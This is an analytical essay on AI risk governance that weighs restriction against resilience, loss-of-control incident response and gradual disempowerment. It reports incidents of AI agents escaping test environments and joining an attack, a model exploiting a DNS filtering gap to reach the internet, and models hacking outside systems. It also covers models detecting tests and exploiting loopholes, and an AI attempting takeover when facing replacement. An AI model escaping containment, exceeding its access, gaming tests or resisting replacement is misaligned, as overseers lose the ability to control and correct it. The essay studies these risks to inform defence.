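Preparation can also make restriction easier. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that leaders will be more willing to shut down critical infrastructure in an AI emergency if society can cope with the shutdown. A minister might hesitate to switch off a model that schedules operations in 200 hospitals, but less so if the staff had practised scheduling by hand.

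### Simple fixes and weak institutions

Liu and colleagues have the reverse worry. A government unwilling to reform its institutions may choose a simple technical fix, announce that it has dealt with the danger and do nothing more. They call this a moral hazard too, because the fix gives later policymakers a false sense of security. Their examples are funding technical AI safety research and improving vaccine production. Improving vaccine production is closer to adaptation than to restriction, so the worry applies to easy fixes in general.

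They offer an argument rather than evidence, and the history of climate policy only partly supports it. Governments did neglect adaptation while they concentrated on emissions, but cutting emissions was never an easy fix. For AI, the worry is most plausible when a restriction is quick and visible. A minister can claim success as soon as a dangerous model is withdrawn, while replacing old hospital computers takes years and attracts little attention.

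Adaptation can also become symbolic. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Beyond hazards and sectors* (2026) finds that adaptation policies increasingly mention risks that spread between sectors, but that far fewer act on them through budgets, legal duties and accountability. An AI resilience plan should therefore name an official responsible for each measure and state how much that official can spend.

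### Climate practices to replace

Several practices that make sense for the climate would mislead an AI agency. The table suggests substitutes.

| Climate practice | Substitute for AI |
|---|---|
| Set one price or limit for all emissions | Set separate limits for each dangerous capability |
| Count every partial cut as progress | Check that a partial restriction delays attackers for long enough to be useful |
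| Postpone some adaptation until the damage grows | Pay for general defences before a capability spreads |
| Leave most sea walls to the countries behind them | Share the cost of repairing software that everyone uses |

### Lessons worth keeping

Starting adaptation early matters even more for AI than for the climate. Governments can begin with measures that help regardless of what the next model can do, such as offline backups.

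Adaptation also needs its own money. The UN's Adaptation Fund depended on emission credits and lost income when their price collapsed. A levy on AI sales could have the same problem, because a pause that reduced sales would also reduce the money for defence. A government could avoid this by guaranteeing a fixed yearly sum and repaying itself from the levy.

Some harm will remain whatever governments do, and they should decide in advance who will pay for it. The UK's fraud refund rules are a better model for AI than the UN's slow-moving loss and damage fund, because under the UK rules victims know beforehand how much they can claim and who has to pay.

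The levee effect is another reason for caution, so inspectors should check how much a hospital depends on AI agents as well as how well it protects them.

Finally, policies need a planned way to change. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends borrowing adaptive management, the practice of revising rules as evidence arrives, from climate and environmental policy. It finds that leading AI frameworks already allow for revision but do not specify what information should prompt it. For example, a regulator could commit to reviewing its restrictions on hacking models whenever open-weight models come within three months of the best closed ones.

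## Does the split work for loss of control and slow social change?

Hazard, exposure and vulnerability are easiest to separate when an outsider attacks something that its owner can protect. A hospital, for example, can replace its old software regardless of what criminals do. Two kinds of AI risk are harder to split this way. In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside human direction and might be able to get past any defence. In slow social change, people come to depend on AI because it is useful, without any attack or accident.

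### If an AI could exploit any weakness

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest case that only the hazard matters. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. A superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at nearly every mental task, would pursue those goals using resources that people need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that it would win without claiming to know how, just as someone playing chess against a far stronger program can expect to lose without being able to predict its moves.

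Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would not work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it, so they want an international ban on building it.

In the risk formula, their view implies that everyone is exposed and that vulnerability stays close to total however much governments spend. An invented example shows why ordinary defences might achieve so little. Suppose a power grid has 100 weaknesses, and an attacker who finds any one of them can shut it down. A criminal gang with an independent 1% chance of finding each weakness has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If engineers fix 99 of them, the gang's chance falls to 1%. An AI with a 90% chance of finding each weakness is almost certain to succeed before the repairs and still has a 90% chance afterwards. The same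 repairs almost eliminate the risk from the gang but reduce the risk from the AI by only a tenth.

A defender who fixed the hundredth weakness would protect the grid from both attackers, because even a superintelligence cannot use a weakness that does not exist. Mathematical proofs can already rule out some kinds of software flaw. But no proof rules out the AI persuading an engineer to let it in.

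### Incidents that people can recover from

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that researchers have neglected planning for loss-of-control incidents because many assume, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that nobody could manage them. It uses a definition of loss of control in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, governments need a plan for doing it. If it is impossible, only work done beforehand can help.

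The best response to a loss of control depends on whether the AI is resisting. Trading systems might react to each other faster than people can follow, without any of them trying to escape control. Automatic circuit breakers suit this kind of accident, and stock exchanges already use them to halt trading after a steep fall. An AI that deliberately resisted would adapt to whatever people did. Officials would have to escalate, from isolating one data centre to cutting networks and, in the worst case, electricity. They would keep each measure in place until they had checked that the threat was gone, since a hidden copy of the AI might otherwise restart.

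Such measures could themselves be catastrophic. A long network failure could stop food deliveries, and a power cut could kill people who depend on medical equipment. The paper therefore recommends using each level of response only for incidents that threaten roughly as much damage as the response would cause.

It proposes two forms of resilience. One lets people regain control by relying on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. For example, robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could keep a manual shutdown that nobody can override through a network. The other helps society survive the shutdown through food reserves, medical supplies and backup power.

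The limits on robots and power stations mainly reduce exposure, because they keep important equipment out of the AI's reach. Food reserves reduce vulnerability to the government's emergency measures as much as to the AI. The four-part version of the split, which adds response, describes this better than the three-part version, which has no obvious place for harm that emergency measures cause.

Being able to survive a shutdown also changes when it makes sense to order one. Suppose that cutting a country's networks for a week would cost £40 billion and would certainly stop an AI that would otherwise do £1 trillion of damage. Officials who want to minimise expected losses should order the shutdown if they think there is more than a 4% chance that the alarm is real. If preparation reduced the cost of the shutdown to £10 billion, the threshold would fall to 1%. A lower threshold matters because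 evidence is likely to be weakest early on, when a shutdown would work best.

The paper adds that good preparation might deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making success less certain. This is speculative, and the paper acknowledges that an AI expecting its developer to replace it soon might try anyway. The paper also does not cover how people would detect an incident, and many of its measures would have limited effect unless most countries adopted them.

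### Which side does the evidence support?

Incidents in 2026 show that people can still stop current systems. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July, and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down. But the agents had escaped through weaknesses that OpenAI had missed, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Stopping these agents is also weak evidence that people could stop an AI far more capable than they are.

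It may be hard to tell when that point is near. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of losing control of an AI system in the next decade, and that in 30% of those cases people could never regain it. The chance of a permanent loss is then 3%. A restriction that halved the chance of losing control would reduce this to 1.5%. Resilience measures that made a third of the permanent losses recoverable would reduce it to 2%, and doing both would reduce it to 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to the assumption that resilience measures could work in a third of these cases, because they expect a superintelligence to defeat any measure of this kind. If they are right, only the restriction would reduce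 the chance of a permanent loss.

Nobody has good evidence for that fraction. The uncertainty is a reason to give the hazard priority when the possible harm is permanent, since restriction helps whichever side is right. Manual shutdowns and food reserves are still worth having, because both are useful against weaker AI systems and food reserves also help in disasters unrelated to AI.

### Exposure before release

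The public can be exposed to an AI model before its release, although many AI policies treat release as the moment exposure begins. This happened on 20 September with an unreleased OpenAI model that was training on a search task. OpenAI had meant to give it only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot.

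OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe. It assumed that the model "could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

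OpenAI stopped the run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that system had existed and worked in September, the model could have been online for less than 16 minutes instead of 2 hours and 45 minutes. Nearly all of that shorter time would have passed before the alarm, so faster detection would now help more than a faster shutdown.

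The known harm from this incident was small, but unreleased models at several companies have done worse:

- Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other systems after someone gave them internet access by mistake.
- A Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a security test. It had guessed passwords that it believed the test allowed it to use, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.
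- Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly, as Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes.

The split can handle these cases if officials measure exposure by what a model can reach instead of how many people use it. A model with no customers but with internet access and working passwords may expose more people than a popular chatbot that can only write text. The Meta case also shows why safety testing has to count as a source of exposure, since testers must give a model some freedom to act to learn what it would do.

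### What happens to rules that begin at release?

A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would miss all these incidents. Checks shortly before release, such as California's reports on new frontier models and the US government's early access, may also come too late. They could reveal a dangerous ability in time to protect customers, but by then the model might have been training or working inside the company for months. Releasing a product to a few users first also leaves this earlier period uncovered.

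OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, likewise applied its risk processes to models released outside the company but to internal models only in some cases. By August, OpenAI had accepted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

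It is unclear whether European law reaches this far. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One question was whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the answers, and formal investigations could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

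Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) also warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts models they don't release. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future.

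Legislators could resolve much of this by requiring earlier checks. A developer might have to test its containment and shutdown systems before a model first uses tools, and review the model's behaviour before employees rely on it. Checks before release would still matter for misuse by customers. However, regulators would need access to secret research, and small laboratories might face paperwork for harmless experiments. Limiting the early checks to models that can act on other computers would reduce both problems.

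### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control without an AI escaping or attacking anyone. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even where they cannot vote, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

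AI could remove that need gradually, through decisions that are each sensible. A company replaces staff because AI is cheaper, a ministry uses it to process claims faster, and people choose AI-made films because they enjoy them. Losing influence in one area can then cause people to lose it in another. If companies no longer need many workers, for example, governments collect less tax from wages and have less reason to care what wage earners want. This can happen even if no AI system is hostile or malfunctions.

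*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this to countries whose rulers live on oil money and neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine want to spread AI tools that make people more productive, so that power does not collect in a few companies. This can conflict with restricting capabilities, because giving more people a powerful model may protect their influence but also gives more criminals access to it.

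Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to Kulveit and colleagues that he doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its owner intends. Owners could then ask their systems to warn them that they were losing influence and to help them keep it. This is a good answer for people who own shares or land, but less reassuring for someone who has only a wage. It is also less reassuring for a company that wants to keep its staff but has a competitor willing to cut jobs, because a perfectly obedient AI would help the competitor too.

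The argument is still a forecast. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others to people, so the history of automation is weak evidence about AI that might do nearly all tasks. Adoption might also be slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. That would give governments more time to respond but might make the change easier to overlook.

### Why the three parts merge

Chin traces both a sudden and a gradual loss of control from hazard to harm. For a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, Chin places most measures early in that sequence, such as halting development when models approach a dangerous level of automated research. For a gradual loss, the hazard is AI that is good at many kinds of work, which is also what people want from it. Restricting it would remove the benefit along with the danger, so most of Chin's measures come later and address how society introduces AI and whether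 people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

In a hypothetical benefits office, giving more claims to an AI system exposes more claimants to the system's mistakes. Experienced staff then leave because they have less to do, which makes the office more vulnerable to a failure. One decision therefore increases both exposure and vulnerability. Reducing the hazard can make both worse, because the office has more reason to use a system that makes fewer mistakes.

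Slow social change has no eruption or storm to prepare for. The IPCC's definition of a hazard includes trends, so it fits this case better than a definition based on events. But officials cannot tell from a trend when to act. When a market falls within minutes, a circuit breaker can halt trading, but there is no such signal when a society gradually loses the ability to run its own services.

### Tracking dependence over time

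The split becomes more useful if officials record hazard, exposure and vulnerability repeatedly instead of scoring the risk once. The table shows such a record for the benefits office.

| Measure | Part of the risk | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decisions that are wrong | Hazard | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Claims that AI decides | Exposure | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Time staff would need to take over all claims | Vulnerability | 1 day | 3 weeks | 9 months |

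The number of claimants who receive a wrong decision from the AI rises from 500 in 2026 to 1,500 in 2028 and 1,900 in 2030, although a manager who watched only the error rate would see steady improvement. The time people would need to take over the AI's work rises much faster, and by 2030 a long outage could leave claimants without money for months.

Records like these allow the office to set a limit before it becomes dependent on the AI. It might decide that staff must always be able to take over within four weeks. In 2028 it would see that it was close to the limit, and could train more staff or stop moving claims to the AI. It could do this without deciding whether the growing problem was one of exposure or vulnerability.

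Dependence that builds slowly can also end in a sudden failure. Chin's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. Automated trading had taken years to spread. Regulators who had tracked how much of the market relied on fast algorithms would have had a reason to prepare for a crash, even without knowing when it would happen.

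Tracking works less well for the wider loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. A government could record the share of national income that goes to wages, or the share of tax revenue that comes from them. Both might fall while most people became richer and had more free time. Whether that is a harm depends on how much influence people ought to keep over their economy and government, which no measurement can settle. A drill can test whether a benefits office could manage without AI, but not whether its government would still respond to people whose work it no longer needed.

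Countries that want to track dependence on AI should start before its use becomes widespread, so that they have a baseline. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but the rate was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A ministry in a country with low use can still record how long its services take without AI and which skills its staff have.

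### Where the split remains informative

One practical test of the split is whether officials can change one part of the risk while leaving the others roughly as they are. The split passes this test for recoverable incidents, since a developer can fix a gap in its network filters, a power company can keep equipment out of an AI's reach, and a city can store food. Each measure works even if the others fail, so it is worth listing them separately and comparing their costs.

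The case of an AI that could defeat every defence fails the test, because spending on exposure or vulnerability would not reduce the risk. The split leaves reducing the hazard as the only option, but only because the analyst has assumed that no defence would work. Officials should debate that assumption openly instead of hiding it in a vulnerability score.

The split works for gradual dependence on AI in a single office, which can train its staff without giving up AI. It mostly fails for a whole society, because the same adoption brings the benefits, spreads the dependence and weakens people's power to reverse it. Governments can still use hazard, exposure and vulnerability to decide what to record, but they need a separate political decision about which kinds of work and authority people should keep.
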